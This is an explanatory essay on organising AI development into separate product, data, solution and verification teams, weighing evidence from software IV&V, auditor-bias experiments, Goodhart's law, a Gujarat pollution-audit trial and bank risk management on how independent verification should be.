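# Separate data, engineering and verification teams in AI development, and what happens when verification is overruled

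## What each team does and why they are kept apart

When AI development teams are separated, one group builds a system, another decides whether it is fit for use, and a third looks after the data both depend on. Large companies have long done something similar by hiring outside accountants to audit their books. In AI the practice is mostly a recommendation so far. NIST's *Audience* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk (now under revision), lists separating those who build and use models from those who verify them as a best practice. Lawmakers have tended to ask for less. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules, 90 of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow for an independent third party, with some offering a choice. When a developer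 assesses its own system, it matters a good deal who inside the company does the checking.

In *Data-Centric Governance*, McGregor and Hostetler (2023) proposed dividing the work among four teams, which they call product, data, solution and verification. It is a position paper based on their experience in research and industry. They illustrate the argument with two fictional companies, Governed Corporation (G-Corp), which follows their advice, and Naïve Corporation (N-Corp), which doesn't. They present a design and predictions about how it can fail, but no measurements of how separated or merged teams perform.

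### How a model is trained and tested

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a modern AI model learns its task from examples, rather than following instructions that somebody wrote, as a conventional program does. The model contains a network of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. To train a model to find cancers in medical images, developers feed it images that a specialist has already marked up. When the model's answer is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to shrink the error. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model does well on those images.

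A model can score well on images it has already seen partly by learning their incidental features, such as the quirks of one hospital's scanner, and then do badly on another hospital's patients. Engineers call this overfitting, and they usually detect it by testing the model on examples that played no part in training. The EU's AI Act makes this distinction in law. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data is used to fit the model's weights, validation data helps developers tune the training settings, and testing data provides "an independent evaluation" before the system goes on the market. *Article 10* of the Act makes these three sets the basis for developing any high-risk system that learns from data.

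Developers test models throughout development, not just at the end. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they typically alternate between training techniques and tests until the results meet the specification. The engineers constantly check scores and act on them, as they should. But by release, they have spent months raising the same scores that are supposed to show whether the model is good.

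McGregor and Hostetler respond by dividing the data differently from the Act. They group training, validation and test sets as "engineering data", all of which is open to the people who build the system. They keep a separate collection, the "evaluation data", which the builders never see and which is used only for the formal verdict. The Act defines testing data by its purpose and leaves open who holds the data or runs the test, whereas the main purpose of the four-team scheme is to control who holds it.

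### The four teams and what passes between them

The product team sets the system's goals and requirements, often as the customer's advocate. In ordinary software, a vague requirement can wait for a later version, but in AI the requirement determines the metric that training optimizes, so a late one forces the engineers to revisit all their work.

The data team collects and prepares the data. It consists of subject experts, such as a radiologist who outlines and labels tumors, and data engineers, who build the labeling tools and maintain the library. McGregor and Hostetler expect this team to outgrow the others on many projects. They say the most common failure they see is companies hiring engineers without budgeting for data, which they compare to hiring a delivery driver without providing a vehicle.

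The solution team builds the product and spends most of its time on edge cases, the unusual inputs that fall just within the range the system must handle. The verification team determines whether the product meets legal and ethical requirements and the organization's own, both before and after release. In a real company, quality assurance, compliance or risk staff may do this work, and an outside auditor can also do it. According to the paper, a general counsel's office can't do it alone because it lacks the engineers.

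The work moves between the teams in a fixed order. The product team writes the formal requirements in coordination with the verification team. The data team uses those requirements to prepare two datasets, engineering data for the solution team and evaluation data for the verification team. The solution team builds a release candidate, and the verification team tests it on the evaluation data and makes the final decision on whether it can ship. Once the system is in use, the verification team monitors whether real-world conditions have drifted from the data and asks the data team for more data when they have.

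In one of the paper's invented cases, G-Corp's product team worries that a system might treat demographic groups unequally, so it requires "fairness across demographic groups", defined as statistically equivalent error rates. The data team builds two datasets with the groups marked, one for the solution team and one for the verification team. The solution team works toward equal error rates on its dataset, the verification team confirms them on the other, and G-Corp releases the system. N-Corp writes down the same requirement but never turns it into data. Its verifiers check the system's inputs and find no sensitive attributes. But one input is the user's location, which correlates with those attributes, so the system discriminates anyway, and nobody finds out until it has harmed real users.

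In that story, N-Corp has a separate verification team, but the team has nothing to measure with. A company can have four separate teams on its organization chart and still experience most of the failures McGregor and Hostetler describe.

They also think the final authorization should be "perfunctory", because the verifiers should already have checked requirements at every stage. If all the checking happens at the end, a failed test forces the company to choose between months of delay and releasing a faulty system. Restraint is harder at that point because the company has already announced the launch date.

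### What the paper predicts when two teams merge

McGregor and Hostetler make a prediction for each of the six possible pairings of the four teams. As a general rule, they predict that one team's interests will come to dominate the other's.

If the solution and verification teams are merged, the people who have to meet the requirements also decide whether the system meets them. The predicted result is that the requirements shift to match what the system can do, even if nobody falsifies anything. For example, if the cancer model is required to catch 95% of tumors but catches only 91%, a merged team could spend another three months improving it, or it could come to believe that 90% was a reasonable requirement all along.

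Merging the product and verification teams fails because they have conflicting aims and the product team has more influence. Verifiers tell the product team when it may ship, while the product team wants fewer limits. In a commercial company, the product team tends to win because its work is more directly tied to revenue.

Merging the data and solution teams gives the engineers access to the evaluation data. Even if they never touch it, nobody can be sure they didn't, so a high score might mean nothing. When the product and data teams merge, the damage is less obvious. The data team starts to serve the product team's priorities, which usually means more data for the engineers and less for the verifiers. The verifiers keep their formal powers but lack the data they need to use them.

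Merging data and verification favors the verifiers instead. They get rich and thorough measurements, but the engineers don't get the data they need to improve on them. A combined product and solution team could set unreasonably high requirements and miss deadlines if the product side dominates, or reduce the product to whatever can be achieved soonest if the engineers do.

Taken at face value, these predictions imply that some mergers do less harm than others. Merging product with solution, or data with verification, would make the product worse or later, but someone could still give an honest verdict on it. A small company that can't staff four teams would presumably do best to merge one of those pairs. The paper makes no such exception. It calls for all four teams to be separate and for each to be judged by its own purpose. The second condition is easy to skip, but verifiers whose bonuses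 depend on the launch date in effect work for the product team, even if they are on a separate one.

None of these predictions comes with data about actual mergers. They rest on two more general claims, that people judge their own side's work leniently and that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, and there is separate evidence for both.

### Why people go easy on their own side

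Financial auditing is a good place to look for leniency because auditors have a professional duty to resist it. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a Big Four firm five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. The half who read that the company had hired them approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the half who read that they were working for an outside investor. The gap is modest, but the only pressure was a statement of who the imaginary client was, and these auditors had reason to be on guard. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice.

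Two further experiments used members of the public as agents for the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. After advising their side, the agents wrote a private appraisal that only the experimenter would see, and earned extra money if it came close to an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. In the first experiment, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Paying agents a share of the outcome instead of a flat fee made no significant difference to these private appraisals. In the second, agents admitted to some bias but underestimated it. Sellers' agents thought their role had added about $1.1 million to their appraisals, which were about $2.4 million above the experts' valuation. These results fit a theory put forward earlier in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and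 colleagues, 2006), that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

A manager who merges two AI teams and then tells everyone to be objective, or even rewards them for it, is relying on a remedy that failed in the laboratory, where paying people for accuracy didn't remove the bias. Giving the judgment to someone who never took a side looks more likely to work.

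Those auditors and agents were judging figures that other people had produced. In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) looked at people who test their own product. They pooled studies of nine tools that clinicians and courts use to predict whether a person will offend, and compared studies by a tool's designers with studies by outsiders. They measured each tool's performance by its diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that the tool flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones.

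That is a twofold difference, and I would be wary of leaning on its exact size.

Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers, and the effect was no longer clear when the reviewers counted moderate-risk people with the low-risk group instead of the high-risk one. The effect could also have innocent causes, since designers may train their raters better and follow the manual more closely. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a 2025 review, raises the same concern about its own field and adds that it is not implying misconduct.

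For AI models the comparison is often impossible because no one independent of the developers has tested them. *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease*, a 2024 review, counted 486 models, including 106 tests of a model on outside data. The reviewers found that none of these tests was independent, since the investigators who developed each model also ran the outside test, in the same article.

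### Goodhart's law

The second claim behind the predictions is Goodhart's law, which applies even to people with no bias. Its popular wording is: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary figures as targets because those figures seemed to move with inflation. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that the relationship then broke down in most cases. It also points out that AI is unusually exposed to this problem because training a model consists of optimizing a measure.

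Choosing between versions of a model is a second round of optimization. Suppose a solution team builds 100 versions, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them all on the same 1,000 test questions. Chance alone spreads the scores, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score around 83%. The team keeps that version and reports 83%, but that version will get only about 80% on fresh questions. Real versions share many of their errors, which makes the inflation smaller but doesn't remove it. The engineers can inflate the score this way without cheating or training on the test questions, just by comparing scores, which McGregor and Hostetler warn can already be a step toward overfitting.

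How much harm this does depends on the gap between the measure and the real goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the matter mathematically. Write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy:

measure = goal + discrepancy

As somebody pushes a measure higher, its correlation with the goal depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the two, meaning how often very large gaps occur. If they are common enough, the highest scores belong mostly to systems with a huge discrepancy and not to systems that serve the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the simplifying assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. They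 found that when both have light tails, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect.

The adage therefore overstates things a little, because some measures remain more reliable than others when they become targets. A developer rarely knows in advance which kind it has, which is a reason to keep one measure that the solution team cannot optimize for. Separate evaluation data will not close the gap between a test and the real world, but it does stop the engineers from exploiting that gap, knowingly or not.

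### Thirty countries, with data from one

In one of the paper's invented cases, both firms plan to sell a device in 30 countries. Each firm's data team finds suitable data from only one country, and its solution team starts building.

At G-Corp, people notice that the data will not support 30 launches, so they change the sales strategy to pilot programs in 29 of the markets. The verification team signs off on shipping to one country. The product succeeds there, which draws people into the pilots elsewhere. N-Corp has justified a multi-million-dollar development budget by promising 30 markets, and it worries that G-Corp will get there first. Its verification team tries to block the launch in every country except the one the data represents, and the company overrules it. The product performs poorly in 29 countries, with several newsworthy incidents, and N-Corp recalls it everywhere, including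 the country where it worked.

Both verification teams reach the same verdict from the same evidence, but the firms already differ in how much money depends on a different verdict. G-Corp also has a way to act on a negative verdict. McGregor and Hostetler describe a "data paradox", in which a developer needs data from real use to build a system fit for real use. They suggest starting with a narrow release and widening it as data comes in, and the 29 pilots can supply that data. A product team can accept a delay with a plan for settling the question much more easily than a flat no.

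The paper's ending is invented. The device could instead have done tolerably well in most of the 29 countries and won N-Corp the market, and the paper doesn't indicate how often that would happen. There is better evidence for what N-Corp's verifiers feared, that a system with good results on one source of data would do much worse on another. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, launched in 2019, competitors built software to spot manipulated videos. The entry that ranked first on videos Facebook had made itself was right about 83% of the time, but on videos from real users it was right about 57% of the time and dropped to 905th place. The entry that ranked first on the users' videos also did worse on them than on Facebook's, falling from about 82% to 65%.

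Those verifiers were a separate team that had looked at the right evidence, and within the story they were correct. Their verdict made no difference because someone else in the company could overrule it. McGregor and Hostetler don't say who that was, or on what authority.

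## Choosing how independent the verification team should be

In the story of the 30 countries, N-Corp's verifiers reached the right verdict, but the company shipped anyway. A company that puts its verifiers on a separate team still has to decide whom they report to, who controls their budget and whose tools they use. Engineers who build spacecraft and military systems have argued about these arrangements for decades, under the name independent verification and validation, or IV&V. They use "verification" to mean checking each stage of the work against the requirements from the stage before, and "validation" to mean running the finished software to see whether it meets the specification. A verification team in an AI company does some of both.

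### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE Standard 1012 on software verification (IEEE, 2004) distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. A team can have any one of these without the others.

Technical independence means that people who did not help develop the software check it and work out for themselves what the problem is and how the system is supposed to solve it. IEEE values this "fresh viewpoint" for catching subtle errors that people close to the work overlook. A fault in a shared tool can hide a fault in the product, so verifiers should use their own tools where they can and, where a second version would cost too much, test the shared one first. Suppose the engineers on a cancer model write a scoring script that counts a tumor as found even when the model has marked the wrong lung. Verifiers who run that script on new images will repeat the mistake,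 however separate their team is.

Managerial independence means that the verifiers belong to an organization separate from the program's developers and managers. The verifiers choose which parts of the system to examine, which techniques to use, when to do the work and which problems to pursue. They send their findings to the developers and the program's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first. This last rule takes almost no money or effort to adopt. A company breaks it whenever the head of engineering can comment on a test report before anyone senior has seen it.

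Financial independence means that somebody other than the developers controls the verifiers' budget. IEEE's concern is that verifiers can't finish their tests if someone diverts their money. In a 1993 report on Space Shuttle software, the National Academies explained that large changes close to a critical deadline call for more independent checking, but the deadline and a tight budget push managers to cut it. In an AI company the budget includes computing time, so a solution team that shares a cluster with the verifiers can leave them too little time to run their tests, even if their salaries are unchanged.

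These definitions have lasted. JDN's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a guide for Malaysian government agencies, cites the 2012 edition of the standard and calls for the firms that agencies hire to be independent in all three ways, in perception as well as in reality. But none of the three kinds of independence gives verifiers the power to stop a release. A team with all three can finish its work and report the results to management, and the organization still has to decide who may overrule it.

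### Matching independence to the danger

Full independence is expensive, so engineers use it selectively. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, sets levels of independence by organizational distance. Depending on how hazardous the item is, the checker must be another person, someone from another team or someone from another department. An outsider can confirm this quickly from an organization chart, but the chart doesn't show whether a checker from another department is running the author's own test scripts.

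IEEE sorts the possible consequences of an error into four classes, from negligible (such as a minor injury or inconvenience to the operator) to catastrophic (loss of life, or extensive financial or social loss). It combines the class with the likelihood of the conditions that would contribute to the error to assign an integrity level from 1 to 4. A catastrophic consequence puts the software at level 3 or 4 however rare those conditions are. At level 4, according to IEEE, regulations and standards generally require verifiers who are independent in all three ways, typically a different company from the developer. At level 3, IEEE considers a looser arrangement appropriate, in which the contractor in charge of the whole system also manages the verifiers. On this scale, a cancer-screening model would be at level 3 or 4 because a missed tumor can kill, while an app that sorts holiday photos would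 be at level 1 or 2.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) applied the same principle to machine learning. AMLAS is a method for building a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Developers who follow it must verify every safety requirement with at least one activity, and all verification must be "sufficiently independent" of development.

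How independent verification needs to be depends on how critical the model is. Some independence can come from the data alone, for instance by compiling the development and verification sets from more than one hospital. For more critical models, the verifying engineers may also need to belong to a different team or organization. Hawkins and colleagues put this guidance in an explanatory note and don't specify the thresholds between levels. They do require a log of how the team verified the model, including the steps taken to keep the verification data away from the developers. The log serves as evidence in the safety case that the verification was independent, and anyone judging the arrangement can ask to see it.

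AMLAS takes the criticality of the model from a safety analysis of the larger system. This works for a pedestrian detector, since engineers can trace the path from a missed pedestrian to a collision. It is much harder for a general-purpose model that both writes code and answers medical questions. AMLAS was mainly meant for models that learn a fixed task from labeled examples. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a system might fail, and that nobody can yet do this for the most advanced AI. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they treat who should build and validate estimates of AI risk as an open question.

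A developer without a criticality rating can't cite low criticality to justify a lower grade of independence. The cautious course is to assume a high rating until there is evidence for a lower one.

### Do independent checkers find more errors?

The direct comparisons come from conventional software, and they conflict. *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999), which NASA's Langley Research Center funded, is the more favorable one. It examined a method that the US Army used. Two groups developed a product from the same requirements, but only one had independent verifiers. The researchers recorded when each group found its errors and how long it took to remove them.

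Arthur and Nance report in *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (2000) that the group with independent verifiers found errors a full phase of development earlier and spent half as much effort removing them. The group also produced better documentation, which Arthur and Nance attribute to the verifiers' constant oversight and their insistence that the developers deal with every anomaly. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), a technical report on the research, adds that the group's finished system was substantially more robust when tested.

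The researchers had only two groups to compare, however many errors they counted, and one may simply have had better programmers. According to Arthur and Nance, both groups also did some verification, and the independent contingent seems to have been added on top of that. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from having more people looking for errors, whether or not they were independent. *A Study and Project-Based Evaluation of the Software Engineering Evaluation System (SEES)* (1997), an earlier report from the same university department, describes its own trial as a "quasi-experiment" that would prepare the way for a more costly true experiment. Arthur is also a committed advocate of independent verification, who subtitled the later paper "A Recipe for Failure", and the risk-assessment studies showed how much better a method can look when the people testing it have a stake in it.

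NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory had a worse experience in the early 1980s. In *Methodology Evaluation*, Page compared two projects that had independent checkers with two earlier ones that didn't, all producing ground software for satellite operations. The checkers and developers worked for the same contractor, but in different parts of it. The checkers were told to verify the requirements and design, run their own system tests, and report everything they found without fixing any of it.

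The checkers did very well on requirements. Mistakes and ambiguities in the requirements made up an 84 to 90% smaller share of the errors found from coding onward than on the earlier projects. But little else improved. Complex design errors were as common as before, and the software had more errors per thousand lines in operation than the laboratory's average. The two projects also cost about 85% more than the earlier pair.

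That last figure is probably exaggerated, because the earlier pair seem to have taken less effort than usual. The development teams on the new projects used 2.2 staff-months per thousand lines of code, against an average of 1.7 for similar work, and the checkers added another 16 to 18%. The total was roughly 50% more than the average project. The developers' slower pace accounts for more of the excess than the checkers' hours do, and Page attributes it partly to the two teams having to deal with each other. The manager of both teams, who was also the customer, had twice as many complaints and conflicts to settle, and Page called the whole arrangement "a management headache".

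It was also the laboratory's first attempt, and Page admits to many mistakes. He still expected independent checking to be cost-effective on larger projects, and on smaller ones where the software would fly on the spacecraft and had to be more reliable. His comparison is no stronger than the one Langley funded, since it had only two projects on each side and they weren't randomly assigned. His checkers were also less independent than IEEE's strictest form requires, because they had the same employer as the developers. The disappointing results could be due to too little independence, mistakes made on a first attempt, or a real lack of benefit.

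The two studies' findings do agree on requirements. In the Langley-funded experiment too, the independent verifiers caught unclear statements in the requirements and design documents before they could cause further errors. When verification starts could also determine whether it pays for itself. Arthur and Nance cite a 1981 analysis which estimated that verification recovers 20 to 28% of its cost through savings elsewhere if it starts at the coding stage, and 92 to 180% if it starts with the requirements. The NASA laboratory started early and recovered far less than that, so a manager shouldn't budget for those savings. But the pattern supports McGregor and Hostetler's advice to involve the verification team when the product team first writes down what the system must do.

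The remaining results carry over less fully to AI. A programmer who learns of an error in conventional software can usually find the faulty lines and change them. When a cancer model misses tumors in older patients, there may be no faulty line to change. Engineers then have to add data and retrain the model, which can make it worse at something else. The effort of removing errors was halved for the first kind of repair, which AI engineers often can't make.

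Two accounts from the space program support using reviewers from outside the development team. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) analyzed records from both the developer and the independent verifiers for several releases of the Space Shuttle's flight software, and concluded that the records reaffirmed the value of independent verification and validation (IV&V). In its software engineering handbook, NASA draws on its own IV&V program, in which reviewers found problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station well into their operation, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. New people and new tools evidently found problems that the insiders had missed. Neither account has a comparison group, however, so we don't know what a second group of insiders would have found with the same time and money.

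### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence comes from a randomized trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired private firms to measure their emissions. Each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the price, and nobody checked the reports for accuracy. The auditors had no part in running the plants, so they would have looked entirely independent on an organization chart.

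In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed this for about half the plants over two years. 3ie, an organization that funds evaluations of development programs, counts 473 plants in the trial, 233 of them under the new system. Those plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a flat fee from a central pool. University of Chicago Urban Labs puts the fee at 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, and the auditors knew this could happen but not when. In the second year, auditors also earned extra for accurate reports.

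Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants passed when they should have failed. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false pass.

Hiring an outside firm, then, does not make a verdict independent. An AI developer that picks its evaluator, negotiates the fee and decides whether to rehire it has set up much the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The evaluator might be more scrupulous than those auditors, but it has the same reason to please the developer who hired it.

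Paying people for accuracy didn't remove their bias in the experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, but it was part of a package that worked in the Gujarat trial. The laboratory subjects had already argued for a buyer or a seller, whereas the reassigned auditors had no obligation to the plants. Paying for accuracy may work better when the people being paid haven't taken a side.

Because the researchers changed everything together, comparing the two groups of plants can't show which change had the largest effect. A company that adopts the flat fee but leaves out the repeat measurements might benefit much less than Gujarat did. The auditors also measured something that another person could measure again and compare with a legal limit. Some AI tests can be repeated in this way, with a second team running the same questions through the same version of a model and comparing scores. But a judgment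 that a model is safe enough to release often has no agreed limit and no single measurement to repeat. The plants also couldn't choose their auditors, whereas a company that designs its own arrangement can change it after a bad result.

Much of the package could still work inside a company. Somebody outside the solution team could set the verifiers' budget before any results come in. A company with several products could assign verifiers to them randomly, so that no engineering manager can request a lenient one. It could also have someone else rerun a random fifth of the verifiers' tests, which would catch carelessness as well as favoritism.

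### The standing of risk officers in banks

An in-house verification team is more like a bank's risk managers than an outside auditor. The bank pays its risk managers to question what their better-paid colleagues want to do.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the strength and independence of risk management at the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies, using hand-collected details of how each bank organized it. The banks that scored high in 2006, before the financial crisis, had less downside risk in 2007 and 2008. Higher scores also went with lower risk over the longer period from 2000 to 2008, after allowing for size, profitability, the chief executive's pay incentives and lasting differences between banks.

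The later published version by Ellul and Yerramilli covers 1995 to 2010. A higher score was followed by lower tail risk (the losses a bank suffers in its worst periods) and a higher return on assets. These results don't support the assumption that strong internal checks reduce profit.

However, nobody assigned risk managers to banks at random. A bank whose board has grown cautious may promote its risk officer and also make fewer bad loans, so the promotion could appear to cause an improvement that came from the board's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to allow for this by modeling how risk and risk controls influence each other over time, but a statistical adjustment can't rule out this kind of explanation the way random assignment did in Gujarat. The index also combines several measures, so the designer of an AI company can't tell from a high score whether the reporting line or another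 part of the arrangement made the difference.

AI companies also have different incentives from banks. A bank that ignores its risk officer and makes bad loans eventually bears much of the loss itself, but when an AI company ignores its verifiers, the harm may fall on patients or strangers, and the company may never pay for it. The company therefore has less reason to listen, and the same organizational structure might achieve less. Still, the bank results suggest that employees with enough standing can restrain their company, a point the Gujarat trial leaves in doubt.

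### A colleague, a separate team, the board or an outside body

IEEE describes five common ways to organize verification and rates each for the three kinds of independence.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded | The developer's staff, working beside the engineers | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Internal | The developer's staff, preferably people who didn't build the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
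| Integrated | A separate organization, working beside the engineers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organization that reports to the contractor in charge of the whole system | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Classical | An organization separate from the developer | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |

An AI developer's options don't match these exactly. The cheapest is to ask a colleague who didn't build the model to check it. The colleague knows the system and can raise a problem the same day, while it is still easy to fix. The closest IEEE equivalent is the embedded checker, whose job is to see that the engineers follow procedure, not to run independent tests or question the original design. This may be enough for a low-stakes product, but for anything else a colleague's approval is a useful early step that shouldn't serve as the formal verdict.

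A separate team under the same manager adds people whose main job is checking. It also keeps access to staff who already know the system, which IEEE sees as the advantage of internal verification. But such a team tends to share the engineers' assumptions, and peer pressure can make it less thorough. If the engineering side controls the budget, a late project will take some of the verification money. Arthur and Nance argue that quality-assurance staff who answer to the same senior manager as the developers have very little influence when time and money are short, and that internal politics often overrides technical concerns.

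In every company, though, the two reporting lines eventually meet, so the company has to decide how high up that should happen. If they meet at an engineering director whose bonus depends on the launch, the verifiers' objection goes to someone who could lose money by accepting it. A chief executive also wants the launch, but has to answer for lawsuits and recalls as well. The board is under less pressure to meet the deadline, but it seldom meets and gets most of its information from the executives it oversees.

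A team that reports to the chief executive or the board can still see unreleased models and training records, and the bank studies offer some support for this arrangement. By IEEE's definitions, however, independence depends on more than the reporting line. A head of verification who reports to the board still lacks financial independence if the team has to borrow computing time from the solution team, and lacks managerial independence if it must test whatever the product team nominates. It may work best for the chief executive to handle daily business with the verifiers while the board sets their budget and decides who leads them, so that an executive who dislikes a verdict can't cut the team or replace its head.

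An outside body can be the most independent verifier, provided the developer doesn't control its selection and pay, but it starts out knowing the least about the system. IEEE therefore expects even classical verifiers to work closely with the developers, so that their findings get back into the work quickly. Arthur and Nance quote an estimate that IV&V, from requirements to deployment, costs 10 to 18% of development costs, with large projects toward the lower end. The estimate is for conventional software and leaves out the time developers lose dealing with the verifiers, which was the larger expense at NASA's laboratory.

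A company can combine these options. For example, a startup with 12 employees and a model that looks for tumors has no departments to separate, but a colleague can test the model during development and an outside radiology group can run the final test. The startup could pay that group a flat fee in advance and have it send the report to the board and the engineers on the same day. It would still be choosing its own examiner, as the plants in Gujarat used to do, so it should at least commit to one before the model is finished, when nobody knows which examiner would be likely to pass it.

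## Weighing a separate team against safety staff inside the engineering teams

A separate verification team knows less about a model than the people who built it. Many engineers would therefore put safety specialists on the engineering team, where they can question design decisions as the team makes them.

There is a good case for putting safety staff inside the engineering teams. Checkers on a separate team may not understand the system well enough to test it properly, and they tend to find problems late, after the engineers have built other things on top of them. Engineers who know that another team handles safety may also stop thinking about it themselves. Some evidence supports each of these worries, although most of it comes from interviews about other ways of dividing the work.

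### What gets lost at the handovers

For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Lewis and colleagues interviewed 45 people at 28 organizations building products around a machine-learning model. About half of the interviewees worked mainly on models, and most of the rest were software engineers or managers. Only six of the organizations were big technology companies.

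The interviewees described trouble at almost every handover. One project manager wanted to claim that a system produced no false positives, which the person working on the model knew was unrealistic. Another interviewee was expected to build a model from a spreadsheet with 50 rows. At a third organization, the product and model teams had different ideas about what inputs the model would get, and they only discovered this late in the project, after a lot of back and forth.

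Testing also suffered. Interviewees from five organizations said their company had assigned it to an existing quality-assurance team that had no experience of testing machine learning and no process for it. Skeptics of separate verification teams have this kind of team in mind, one that is independent but unable to do the work. Given a cancer-detection model, such a team might confirm that the software opens every image without crashing but never test whether it finds tumors in scans from an unfamiliar hospital.

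But these organizations had mostly divided their staff by skill, into data scientists and software engineers, and the team that built a model almost always measured its accuracy too. Nahar and colleagues found that this often went badly. Several model teams had no systematic way of evaluating their work and relied on occasional "ad-hoc inspections". Colleagues who couldn't see how a model had been tested, or what the results were, became reluctant to use it.

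The study documents problems caused by handovers and by letting builders check their own work. Merging the teams would not necessarily fix the handover problems, since some data scientists worked in isolation even within a single small team. The better teams defined responsibilities more carefully and wrote down what each side expected of the other. Two organizations developed the product and the model in parallel and reported fewer problems, because data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early. That is a small sample, and at several organizations the researchers spoke to only one person, so they heard only one side.

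### The low status of data work

The data team supplies all the others, so its mistakes affect the most teams. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people in mid-2020 who were applying AI to high-stakes problems such as cancer detection and landslides in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They used the term "data cascade" for a series of harmful effects that starts with a problem in the data and grows as the project goes on. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% two or more in a single project.

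In one example, developers trained models on perfectly clean images to detect eye disease, and the models failed in use when images had small specks of dust. In another, a team in India predicted where poachers would strike, but patrollers disputed the locations, and most poaching attacks were found to be missing from the data. The patrollers were already short of resources, and following the predictions could have drawn them away from places that needed them.

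About 43% of interviewees reported a cascade in which developers made decisions about data without knowing enough about the subject. Experts in the subject were often available, but developers mostly used them to collect data or to sort out problems afterwards. About 21% reported a cascade caused by poor documentation between organizations. The slowest cascades took two to three years to appear, by which time the system was usually in use.

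Sambasivan and colleagues attribute much of this to incentives. Developers could earn publications and job offers for a better model, but better data was hard to measure and seldom rewarded. Giving data work to a separate team could make that worse if engineers come to treat the team as a commodity supplier. It could also help, because a data team with its own head and budget has someone to argue for it. The study can't show whether a separate team helps or hurts, because its percentages come from people's accounts of their own projects and it did not compare companies that had separate data teams with companies that didn't.

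There is still a reason to let subject experts work across team boundaries. A radiologist who labels tumors all day but never hears how hospitals will use the model can't warn anyone that the images are cleaner than the ones it will be used on. Nahar and colleagues found that model teams were noticeably more satisfied when they could hire their own data collectors and set expectations for them. The teams' satisfaction is a good sign for engineering data, which is meant to help them, but a poor guide to the quality of evaluation data, because useful evaluation data may make them unhappy.

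### Safety as somebody else's job

*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, a 2020 review by Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, describes a "many hands" problem. Engineers may see themselves as responsible for the quality of one product and expect managers, liability officers or social-responsibility staff to consider its wider effects. Ethicists hired for that purpose may have an advisory role with no real say. Everyone can then assume that a colleague has dealt with the problem.

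Nahar and colleagues found a mild version of this in their interviews. Model teams usually didn't feel responsible for testing speed, memory use or fairness, and only two of the interviewees on those teams had ever received a fairness requirement. Some considered their work done once they had delivered a model and measured its accuracy. Several product teams had no plan for testing the whole product with the model inside it.

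However, people at those companies neglected safety mostly because nobody had assigned the work, not because a verification team existed. Schiff and colleagues call for a concrete division of labor, which a company can adopt with or without a separate team. A company with a separate team can discourage complacency by treating every serious fault the verifiers find as a fault in the engineering work as well. The solution team then has a reason to look for faults before the verifiers do.

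### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has argued more than once for integrating safety staff into other teams. In 2024 the leaders of its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, resigned. Aaron Holmes, a reporter at The Information, wrote that OpenAI then moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm, saying it did not want to keep them cloistered. Holmes thought the critics had good reason to be skeptical, partly because the new structure seemed to give the chief executive, Sam Altman, more power.

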